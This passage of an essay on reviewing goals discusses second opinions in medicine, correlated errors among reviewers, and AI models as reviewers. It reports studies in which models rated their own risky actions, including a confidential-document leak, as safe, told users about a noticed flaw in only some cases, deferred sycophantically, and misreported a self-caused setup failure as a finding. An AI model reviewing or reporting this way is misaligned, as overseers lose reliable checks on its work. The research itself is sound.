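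Piepkorn and colleagues also tried sending out only the cases that the first pathologist had called melanoma, which is roughly what some laboratories require. This didn't reduce errors, because the melanomas that the first pathologist had diagnosed as something milder never reached a reviewer. Reviewing the cases where the first pathologist wanted help brought the error rate down to 45.5%. A company that reviews only the goals that look risky would similarly miss the risky goals that look safe.

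The reference diagnosis was itself a careful opinion, and these were hard cases. Second opinions can help more on easier questions. *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection* examined how laboratories score breast cancer samples for three markers that guide treatment. Single readings matched the reference scores 81% of the time, and readings with second opinions matched them 91% of the time. Readers are probably less likely to share a bias when scoring a stain than when deciding whether a mole looks dangerous, so more of their errors are random ones that another reader can correct.

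### From what the patient has to whether to treat it

These answer keys all concern what the patient has, which is a factual question, like what margin the valve suppliers earn. An operation is more like the 15% price target. It is a means to a broader goal of the patient's, and a surgeon can perform it flawlessly even when the patient should not have had it. A second opinion on whether to operate is therefore closer to reviewing a goal.

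Doctors disagree about treatment much more than about diagnosis. In the lung cancer study, the two opinions differed on the diagnosis for 9% of patients and on the therapy for 37%. For Best Doctors the figures were 14.8% and 37.4%. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, 29 of the 42 patients with a better treatment plan had the same diagnosis as before.

One reason is that a treatment plan involves trade-offs. Four of the lung patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering got a plan that was harder on them in the short term but improved their prognosis. Whether that is worth it depends partly on the patient, so a biopsy can't settle it. Similarly, the right balance between cheap valves and a second supplier depends on what the company wants.

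The direction of the change may depend on who gives the second opinion. Of the 42 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering, 21 ended up with less surgery or none, and only six with more. *German second-opinion network for testicular cancer* covers 926 cases in which urologists submitted a plan online and an expert replied within two days. It also found that when the opinions differed, the result was more often less treatment than more. But Jahanzeb cites a survey of 238 American men with prostate cancer, whose urologists recommended surgery in 71% of first opinions and 91% of second ones, including for low-risk disease. Perhaps men who already wanted an operation sought out a surgeon, or perhaps they asked a second member of a profession that favors operating.

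### Making the second opinion compulsory

The second surgical opinion program is the closest thing medicine has to a mandatory review of goals. *Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Worner, Chen and colleagues, 1997) traces these programs to the 1970s, when their founders hoped to improve care and control costs. Many insurers required a second opinion for elective operations. Early studies were encouraging, with a high percentage of patients who got a second opinion not having surgery.

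Critics objected from the start. According to Medical Economics, one of them, Paulshock, worried that the campaign against unnecessary surgery would keep patients from operations they needed. Several programs accepted second opinions only from doctors on the insurer's own panel, and the insurer saved money whenever one of them advised against surgery.

The other criticism was about evidence. Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) reviewed the research and found that every study lacked at least one of three things: a proper control group, a full measure of costs and outcomes, or enough time and scale. They concluded that the programs' value "remains an open question". A control group matters because counting the operations that second doctors reject can overstate how many are avoided. Some patients would have backed out anyway, and others find a third doctor who says yes. The count could also understate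 the benefit, because a surgeon who expects a check may stop proposing doubtful operations.

Later work on back surgery shows why trusting the early numbers is risky. Ferreira, Zadro and colleagues (2022), in *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, found 12 studies, none of them randomized and 11 of poor quality. The rate of agreement that surgery was necessary ranged from 0% to 83% across studies, though the 0% came from a panel that saw only 11 patients. Two of the studies followed American health plans that required patients to see a physiatrist, a doctor who treats back pain without operating, before seeing a surgeon. Surgery fell by 29% in one plan, from 2.7 to 1.9 operations per 1,000 members, but rose by about 9% over five years in the other.

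Ferreira and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference. One is that the successful plan used physiatrists at specialized spine centers, while the other accepted any physiatrist. The other is that the researchers tracked the less successful plan for longer. Its surgery rate dropped by 9% before climbing back, so the requirement may only have delayed operations, and a study that ended in 2011 would have reported a success. The plan's spending before surgery also rose by 83% per member, with spinal injections the largest part of the increase.

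It is also unclear whether the patients who avoided surgery were better off. In a Brazilian program, reviewers endorsed surgery for only 34% of 425 patients whose first doctor had recommended it. A year later, the patients they steered towards other treatment reported about as much pain and disability as those they sent for surgery. But more than 70% of the patients never filled in the follow-up questionnaires, so this is not good evidence that the reviewers caught mistakes.

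The best evidence comes from childbirth. Althabe, Belizan and colleagues (2004), in *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections*, randomly assigned hospitals in Latin America either to require a second opinion before a caesarean or to carry on as usual. The policy prevented 22 caesareans during labor per 1,000 deliveries, with no sign of harm to mothers or babies and no drop in mothers' satisfaction. As far as the trial could measure, some of the operations were therefore unnecessary. But the effect was small, and its range of uncertainty runs almost down to zero.

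The whole reduction in caesareans came from unplanned operations. *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section* reports an increase of 0.2 percentage points in planned caesareans, which is indistinguishable from no change. Planned caesareans may more often have a solid medical reason, leaving few unnecessary ones for a second opinion to prevent. Or a doctor and a mother who settled on an operation weeks ago may be harder to persuade than a doctor deciding in the middle of the night. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters for long delegations, where the principal has usually settled on the goal well before anyone reviews it.

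## Choosing a reviewer whose mistakes differ from the principal's

In the melanoma study, adding more generalist pathologists barely lowered a generalist's error rate, because they all tended to grade moles too mildly. A purchasing director who asks another buyer to check the 15% target could gain just as little. How much a reviewer adds depends on how often the reviewer and the principal each miss a flaw, and how often they miss the same one.

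### The chance that both miss a flaw

Consider only the goals that really are flawed. The principal misses a share p1 of them, and the reviewer misses a share p2. If their misses are unrelated, both miss p1 × p2. To allow for related misses, score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The correlation r between the two sets of scores is the actual rate of joint misses minus p1 × p2, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so rearranging gives:

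P(both miss) = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the director misses 60% of flaws and the reviewer misses 50%. The first term is then 0.30 and the square root is about 0.245.

| r | Both miss | Together they catch | Share of the director's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 60% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 17% |

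The director alone catches 40% of the flaws, so a correlation of 0.4 cuts the reviewer's contribution from 30 percentage points to 20. At 0.8, the pair catches about as many flaws as the reviewer would catch alone. This is nearly the worst case, because the pair can't miss more flaws than the reviewer misses. The table also assumes that the reviewer reports every flaw and the director acts on every report.

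### Why reviewers who never meet fail together

Having two people work separately does not guarantee that r is close to zero, though software engineers once relied on that assumption. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer compares the outputs. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. This is safe unless both programs make the same mistake at once.

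Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs.

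Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been unrelated, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

Studying at different universities didn't prevent the students from making the same mistakes, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Experience didn't prevent it either, because the most experienced real-time programmer made several mistakes that others also made. In one shared mistake, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 180 degrees or zero, and handled only one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson thought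 the specification was clear, so they didn't blame it for the shared faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why this should happen. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programmers picked at random, who never communicate, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives:

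P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often two people would fail together if their failures were unrelated. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice people who work separately will fail together more often than chance would predict.

The same reasoning applies to reviewing goals. Suppose half of all flaws are commercial and half are technical, and that buyers miss 20% of the commercial ones and 80% of the technical ones. A single buyer then misses 50% of all flaws. Two buyers both miss 4% of the commercial flaws (0.2 × 0.2) and 64% of the technical ones (0.8 × 0.8), which averages 34%. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss only 25%. The correlation between their misses (r) is 0.36, even though each buyer judged every case without consulting the other.

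An engineer who misses 80% of the commercial flaws and 20% of the technical ones is no better overall than the second buyer. But if the engineer replaces that buyer, the director and the engineer both miss only 16% of the flaws (0.2 × 0.8 for either kind), which is fewer than if their misses were unrelated. The best reviewer for the director is therefore someone who finds the director's hard cases easy, and keeping the reviewer in another building does not achieve this.

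A reviewer whose mistakes differ from the principal's is difficult to find because some cases are hard in several ways at once. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined faults in independently written programs and found that apparently different logical errors could still make the programs fail on the same inputs. Two reviewers might likewise approve the valve target for unrelated reasons, one because they trust the margin estimate and the other because they assume the quality department will catch any bad valves.

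AI coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that agents from several companies had written in three programming languages. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be bigger than the smallest circle that contains them.

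Taking a majority vote among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. Voting does help, but more than half of the 387 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Voting overrode the failures of that one program but did much less about the mistakes that many programs shared.

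### What a panel is worth

A company might hope to get around shared mistakes by asking more people. Suppose k reviewers each make errors of the same size, and every pair of reviewers has a correlation of r. Averaging their judgments reduces the variance of the error by less than a factor of k, and the panel is worth this many unrelated reviewers:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, this approaches 1/r, which is also the upper limit for one person guessing repeatedly. If r is 0.4, a panel of any size is worth at most two and a half people.

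Most of the recent measurements come from AI models, because researchers can easily ask many of them the same thousand questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on each question. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 unrelated votes. On two other sets of questions they were worth 2.35 and 2.48.

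In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, using five small models with two prompts each. They also tested three leading models from different companies. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product labels for an online store.

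| Study | Panel | Average r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 7 models, 3 prompts each | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli estimates that human panels were worth 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 votes on the three sets of questions, about twice as much as the models. This comparison probably overstates people's advantage. Kohli drew ten labels at random for each question and treated the annotators as interchangeable, which hides any habit that one annotator carries from question to question. The majority's answer was also used as the right answer, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. The models may well share more errors than people do, but these estimates don't establish by how much.

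Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong answers. Some of that gap must come from the questions, since one wrong answer is usually more tempting than the others. But agreement also varied between pairs of models. It was higher among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

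A different brand is weak evidence that a reviewer's mistakes will differ from the principal's. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family (about 0.44) than between models from different families (about 0.39), and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for rough numerical estimates, the task closest to guessing a supplier's margin. The errors of 15 small models had correlations of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the measure, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike.

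Changing only the prompt usually achieves even less. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that unrelated failures would have allowed, but only 27% when one model wrote all three. Varying the instructions made almost no difference. The programs' failures also coincided more on unusual inputs, such as the largest value allowed, where a second opinion would be most useful.

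A single r can also mislead. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation figure could capture how joint failures vary from case to case, and Hossain and colleagues give an example. They changed the answer key so that more of the errors fell on cases where one group of judges shared a bias. The correlation between the judges' votes dropped from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent, but its majority verdicts became less reliable. For the director, an average r of 0.3 could mean that the reviewer catches nearly every mistake about prices but almost none about pollution.

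### When difference beats skill

The director may have to choose between an expert who thinks like a buyer and a less skilled reviewer who thinks differently. The joint-miss formula can compare the two, again with invented numbers and a director who misses 60% of flaws.

| Reviewer | Misses alone | r with the director | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran valve buyer | 40% | 0.6 | 62% |
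| Manufacturing engineer | 50% | 0.2 | 65% |
| Retired judge | 70% | 0 | 58% |

The engineer is a better choice than the veteran buyer despite missing more flaws. With an r of 0.2, the engineer could miss up to about 56% of flaws before the veteran became the better choice. The judge shares none of the director's blind spots but doesn't know enough about valves for this to matter.

Hossain and colleagues compared a panel of three leading models with a mixed panel of eleven, which added three more leading models and five small ones. The mixed panel's errors were much less correlated. On the first set of questions, the three leading models averaged 92% correct and the small ones 66%, and the three-model panel won by 93.3% to 91.5%. On the second set, the averages were closer, at 71% and 65%, and the mixed panel won by 71.3% to 68.0%. These margins amount to only seven and ten questions, but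 they go in the expected direction, since differing mistakes help more when the skilled reviewers aren't much better than the others.

A low error correlation doesn't by itself make a reviewer useful, because a coin toss has one too. On the first set of questions, the leading and small models had an error correlation of only about 0.07. With these averages, the formula gives a small model that would disagree with about 55% of a leading model's mistakes, compared with about 40% for another leading model. Tossing a coin between the two responses would catch 50%. The small model would also object to about seven correct answers for every mistake it caught, and the leading model to about one. Whether seven false alarms are too many depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do, but the director would have to be able to tell good objections from bad ones.

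It isn't settled whether better reviewers generally share more mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, as did Hossain and colleagues. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways on programming problems. They had removed problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, which may explain some of the difference. Another possible explanation is that on questions with a fixed set of answers, strong models err only when a wrong answer is tempting, whereas a program can be wrong in many more ways.

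The safest way to find a useful difference is probably to ask where the director's beliefs, such as the 25% margin, came from. A buyer from a rival company who reads the same trade magazine is financially independent of the pump company but likely to make the same mistake. Someone who has run a foundry's accounts has seen actual costs, and might be the right choice to catch this flaw even if they know less about purchasing than anyone else on the list.

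The choice is harder when the director can't name the flaw in advance. One approach is to list the main assumptions behind the goal and ask which of them the candidate has learned about from another source. If there are none, a more skilled reviewer is the better choice, since they may at least notice arithmetic errors, missing evidence or contradictions in the plan. If the candidate knows about one important assumption from direct experience, a moderate lack of general skill matters less.

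### What unanimous approval proves

Suppose 30% of a company's goals are flawed, and a reviewer approves half of the flawed ones and 90% of the sound ones. One reviewer's approval lowers the chance that a goal is flawed from 30% to 19%. Approval from three such reviewers lowers it to about 7% if their judgments are unrelated. If the three always reach the same verdict, the company still sees three approvals, but the chance stays at 19% because the second and third add no information.

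All nine models in Kohli's study agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been unrelated, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Some questions were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may have been defensible. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the overlap in errors, because the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

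Unanimity was much more reliable in Scarinci and colleagues' work. An expert checked 100 product labels on which all 21 judge setups had agreed and overturned none, even though the 21 were worth only about 2.6 votes. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. In every sampled case, the judges had agreed with the existing label in the product data, which gave an extra check. It is also easier to judge whether a laptop stand is silver than whether a price target is wise. Unanimous approval is weaker evidence on questions that tend to mislead everybody than on questions reviewers rarely get wrong.

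Majority votes have a related problem because members who share a mistake can outvote the one who doesn't. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but some of those answers were surely lucky guesses, and nobody knows in advance which model to believe.

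For a goal review, this is a good reason to read the objections instead of counting them. The joint-miss formula assumes that one objection counts as a catch, as with the railway signals. If five reviewers vote on the valve target and four trust the trade magazine, the fifth loses the vote even with a supplier's cost sheet as evidence. The director can check that cost sheet in an afternoon. Treating every objection as a reason to stop would produce too many false alarms, but checking the particular fact behind it is usually much less disruptive.

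### Mistakes that every available reviewer shares

Some flaws will get past any reviewer the company could appoint. The people who know the most about valve prices learned from one another, so they may have picked up the same mistaken beliefs along with their skill. A reviewer from outside the trade won't share those beliefs but may not know which questions to ask. If the company can't find someone who knows valve prices and has a different background, it needs evidence beyond a reviewer's opinion, such as the supplier's accounts or a test of the cheaper valves.

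Cultural assumptions are harder to deal with because there may be no accounts to consult. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four AI models yes-or-no questions about features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of 3,000 items. The title suggests that the models inherited an imperial view of the world's scripts. That is plausible, but the errors could also arise because obscure scripts are hard to know about, and the count of shared errors doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

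Those questions at least had an answer key from outside the models. But a study can only count an error if its answer key doesn't share it, so measured correlations leave out whatever the reviewers and the people who wrote the key both get wrong. The true r could be higher than the measured one, particularly on moral questions. If everyone the pump company might hire regards some dumping as a normal part of casting metal, they will all approve a price target that depends on it. They would also get full marks on a test whose author thought the same. People who live downstream of the foundry would probably object, but a purchasing department is unlikely to consider them as reviewers.

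## Using an AI model as the reviewer

The director could also ask an AI model whether the 15% target is a good idea. A model can read every bid, repair bill and board paper in minutes and do so again every night, and it has no bonus at stake. It will probably share some mistakes with other models, since the nine AI judges in Kohli's study were worth only about two independent ones. But one more reviewer costs so little that the director may want it anyway.

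The director can put the question to the purchasing agent in the conversation where it has been working, open a new conversation with the same model, or use a different company's model. A language model works from the text in its conversation, so in a new one the model has only what the director gives it, without the months of the agent's own bids, plans and reports that fill the old one.

### Asking the agent that did the work

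Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge their own actions. In the baseline, the user opened a new conversation, presented an action such as a piece of code, and asked the model to rate it out of ten. In a second version, the code was in the model's own previous reply, and the user asked for the rating as a follow-up. In a third, the model wrote the code and rated it in a single reply. The researchers compared ratings of the same code, so any difference had to come from where the code appeared, not its quality.

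The models tended to rate an action as more correct, or less risky, when it stood in their own turn. The clearest evidence comes from repairs to real software, because the software's own tests show which repairs work. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working repairs from broken ones with a score called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen working repair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half:

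AUROC = P(working repair rated higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect reviewer would score 1. The model scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the repair was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair in one reply. The share of pairs it put in the wrong order therefore rose from 1% in a new conversation to 8% and 11% in the other two cases. Most of the drop in score came from broken repairs, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

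Some of the other shifts were larger. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve code containing a security flaw. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more before it answered made no consistent difference.

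Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure code in new conversations and told them that they had written it, told them that another model had, or didn't mention the author. A model's average ratings in these three cases typically stayed within half a point of each other. When the researchers put another model's code into the previous turn, the leniency usually shrank or disappeared, although it persisted in some tests of computer use. The leniency was strongest when the model's own text appeared where the model had originally written it, which suggests that models recognize their own answers in some way that a label doesn't trigger.

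This means the director doesn't need to hide who wrote a plan, but the plan should go into a new conversation. It also means a company can easily overrate its reviewer. The same-conversation set-ups also scored 0.99 when Khullar and colleagues tested them on another model's code, and the weakness appeared only on the reviewer's own code.

This bias could affect the agent's review of the 15% target even though the director set it. By June the agent has written forecasts and negotiated contracts on the assumption that suppliers can afford the cut, so asking it whether the target makes sense partly asks it to judge its own work. If the director asked the same model in January to suggest a target, the goal itself is the model's output. The experiments used short, simple exchanges, so they don't give an exact figure for a year-long delegation.

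### Opening a new conversation

A model forgets its earlier work as soon as it starts a new conversation, whereas the casino players needed weeks to forget theirs. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, March 2026) tested whether starting a new conversation helps a model find errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean. Five errors were then planted in each of these 30 artifacts, for a total of 150. The same model reviewed the artifacts in several ways, three times each. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) added reviews of the same artifacts by models from OpenAI and Google.

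Both studies score a review on two things. Precision is the share of its objections that match a planted error, and recall is the share of the planted errors that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6, same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
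| Opus 4.6, new conversation | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, new conversation | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new conversation | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

The figures are averages over many reviews, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the other two. Here, the reviewers in new conversations saw only the artifact, without the request that produced it.

A review in a new conversation clearly beat a second review in the old one. The second review, which could see the first, seems to have added noise, since a smaller share of its objections matched a planted error. But a review in a new conversation was not clearly better than a single review in the old one, because the 1.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

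That last result depends on Song's decision to leave out one of the three batches of same-conversation reviews. In that batch, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have been real model output. Including it would have made the new conversation's advantage statistically significant. Leaving it out seems right, but the remaining records of Opus 4.6 reviews can't be checked against raw output either. The scores also varied a lot between batches, with the new conversation's F1 ranging from 23.7% to 37.2%.

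Khullar and colleagues found that staying in the same conversation made reviews clearly worse, while Song found that it made them hardly any worse. One likely reason is that the model inserted the errors in Song's artifacts on request, in separate sessions, so it had not come to believe them while doing the work. Khullar and colleagues found that leniency mostly disappeared when the reviewer hadn't produced the work. Planted errors may therefore make self-review look better than it is. This matters for reviewing goals because a principal who sets a flawed goal usually believes in it.

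### Going to another company's model

The October study compared pairs of reviews to test whether the second reviewer should be another copy of the first. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a new conversation, together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%). Of those 85, Opus 4.6 found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. If the two models' misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found about 96.

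The 14-point gain is too large to be luck in this sample, but the difference between the models may not have caused it. Replacing the second Opus 4.6 review with one by GPT-5.4 changes both who made the reviewer and how good it is, since GPT-5.4 found as many errors in one review as Opus 4.6 found in two. A fairer test compares the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 artifacts where every review worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. That is a gain of only about 4 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 2 to a gain of 10.

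So most of the improvement may have come from the reviewer's skill. To separate the effect of skill from the effect of using a different model, a researcher would need two equally skilled models, each reviewing its own work and the other's. Song used only one model to produce the artifacts and one reviewer at each skill level.

Using a different model as the reviewer probably still helps somewhat. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in separate new conversations shared 52% of their combined correct findings on average, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. Opus 4.6 in a new conversation scored highest on its own code, but on the tutorials all six set-ups with another company's model beat all four with Opus 4.6. A goal and the reasons for it look more like a tutorial than like code, which is a weak reason to prefer another company's model. That model should be a capable one, because Gemini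 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer in the study, did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work in the same conversation.

A different model also makes its own mistakes. About 9% of the false alarms by other companies' models seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of these the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer with outdated knowledge of the valve market could object that a new supplier isn't real. The director can check such an objection quickly, but checking many becomes tiresome.

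Another reason to use a different model applies when the reviewer must choose between plans. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models systematically favored their own output. They treat this as a separate problem from leniency in the old conversation, because it depends on the text itself and not on where the text appears. Some of that research attributes the bias to familiarity, because models favor wording that they find predictable. If so, a new conversation won't remove it. Suppose the head of operations writes a plan that keeps two suppliers in business, and the purchasing agent writes one that gives every order to the cheapest. A new copy of the agent's model might favor the agent's plan even if it is worse.

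### Flaws in the work and flaws in the goal

These experiments mostly test whether a model can find defects in finished work, such as a broken repair or a wrong number in a tutorial, rather than in the instructions behind it. Reviewers that weren't shown the original request couldn't have objected to it. Hiding the request may be sensible when the aim is a fresh look at the work, but a reviewer needs to see it to review the goal.

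Results for different kinds of error give some idea of what would happen. In new conversations, Opus 4.6 found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the errors that depended on where the work would be used. GPT-5.4, when it could see the original request, found 58% and 26%. A wrong belief about supplier margins resembles a factual error, while a conflict with the company's need for two suppliers resembles the other kind, since the target looks fine until someone considers the factory it applies to.

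A model can also overlook a flaw in its own plan. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment at Epoch AI, a research group, in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set the limit on their output length too low, a mistake nobody had planted, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, without questioning its own set-up.

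### Challenging a premise

The purchasing target rests on the premise that suppliers earn a 25% margin. A reviewer has to notice that this is an assumption, and *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) offers some evidence about when models do. It reports that models react differently to a missing premise than to a false one. They adopt an unsupported premise and build fluent reasoning on it if it is usable for the task, but they don't adopt an equally unsupported premise that has no bearing on the answer. The 25% margin is highly usable, because a model can calculate from it that a valve costs $7.50 to make and that a price of $8.50 still leaves a profit.

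Asking directly whether a premise is sound may not help much either. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rested on a false assumption. When asked to check the premise, four of the models reached an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.67, and the fifth did worse than chance. One of the models rated nearly every question as sound, with an average soundness score of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for those with false premises. The models named in the results are small, and the best models of late 2026 should do better. But a company that wanted a cheap nightly check might use a small model.

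The director would probably be safer leaving the premise out and asking the model for it. The model would have to answer "What do valve makers earn on each valve?" from evidence, ideally suppliers' accounts, whereas it could answer "Suppliers earn 25%, so is a 15% cut realistic?" with arithmetic alone. None of the studies tested this wording on a business goal, but the advice follows from the finding about usable premises.

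### Agreeing with the principal

The closest thing an AI reviewer has to deference is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the researchers added a wrong answer to each problem as the user's own opinion. Performance fell by 7%, 11% or 34%, depending on how they presented the answer. Good reasoning gave little protection, and some of the strongest models became highly vulnerable when the wrong answer came with a model-written justification. A director who asks for a review will usually attach the case for the target, and may well have used an AI model to write it.

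*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how bad advice affects agents doing longer tasks. The researchers added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task in six existing tests of AI models, such as a guess that a bug is in the wrong file. The task and the right answer stayed the same, so a lower score shows the effect of the bad advice. Five models lost up to 46.7% of their original score, although one did slightly better on one test. Claude Opus 4.8 generally resisted the bad advice best.

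The researchers then tried two kinds of warning. One described the problem of misleading suggestions in general terms, and the other named the wrong suggestion. The table shows the change in score compared with the same task without bad advice.

| Model and task | No warning | General warning | Suggestion named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, customer service | −25.9% | −15.0% | −0.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, customer service | −26.5% | −7.3% | −6.5% |
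| Gemini 3.1 Pro, command line | −46.7% | −18.3% | −3.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, command line | −20.0% | +1.7% | +4.7% |

A general warning is worth including because it takes only a sentence and usually recovers a good part of the loss. Naming the wrong suggestion usually works even better, but a director who already knows which belief is wrong doesn't need a reviewer to find it. The newer model also needed less help on the command line.

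When the models went along with bad advice, they usually accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it. They did this in 54% to 89% of these cases, depending on the model, and appealed to the user's authority in only 2% to 10%. So telling a reviewer to check each claim against a document would probably help more than giving it permission to disagree, which would address a fairly small part of the problem.

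### Noticing a flaw and reporting it

Agents failed differently in customer service tasks, where another model plays a customer whose request includes a mistaken belief, for instance that an upgrade to business class will solve the problem. Wu and colleagues could read both the agent's private reasoning and its messages to the customer. On average, the agent identified the flaw in its private reasoning in 92% of conversations, but in 23% to 34% of those, depending on the model, it never told the customer. In the catch formula, the product of "see" and "report" is therefore about 0.61 to 0.71. A general warning made the agents speak up more often.

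Another test used a customer who kept insisting until the agent explained why the idea was wrong. In most cases this made performance a little worse. One agent correctly refused compensation for a completed flight, but when the customer grew angry, it passed the case to a human unnecessarily. An AI reviewer may back down in a similar way if the director argues with every objection. The director would do better to ask for a written review and read all of it before replying.

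A model can also object so gently that nobody notices. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that pushback tends to come mixed with hedging and friendly phrasing. In a study with crowdworkers, people sometimes took a reply that corrected the user as neutral or even as agreement. A busy director is likely to read "ambitious but achievable with careful supplier management" as approval. Requiring the reviewer to choose between "continue", "change" and "stop", and to give its reason in one sentence, would make an objection harder to miss.

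In all these experiments, the agent's task is still sound. The user's advice is bad, but the bug still needs fixing, so the agent can judge the advice by whether it helps fix the bug. When Wu and colleagues ordered agents to follow the wrong suggestion every time, the agents still solved 50% to 61% of one set of software tasks, because they could run the tests and see that the suggestion had failed. An agent given a price target has no such test, and its only measure, the unit price, improves as the flawed goal does its damage. The computer tasks of Shayegani and colleagues are closer to this case because the instruction itself was unwise, and models intended to proceed about four times in five. But that study tested the agents doing the work, not a separate reviewer whose only job was to judge the instruction. Such a reviewer would presumably object more often, and perhaps too often.

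### When one AI reviews another's project

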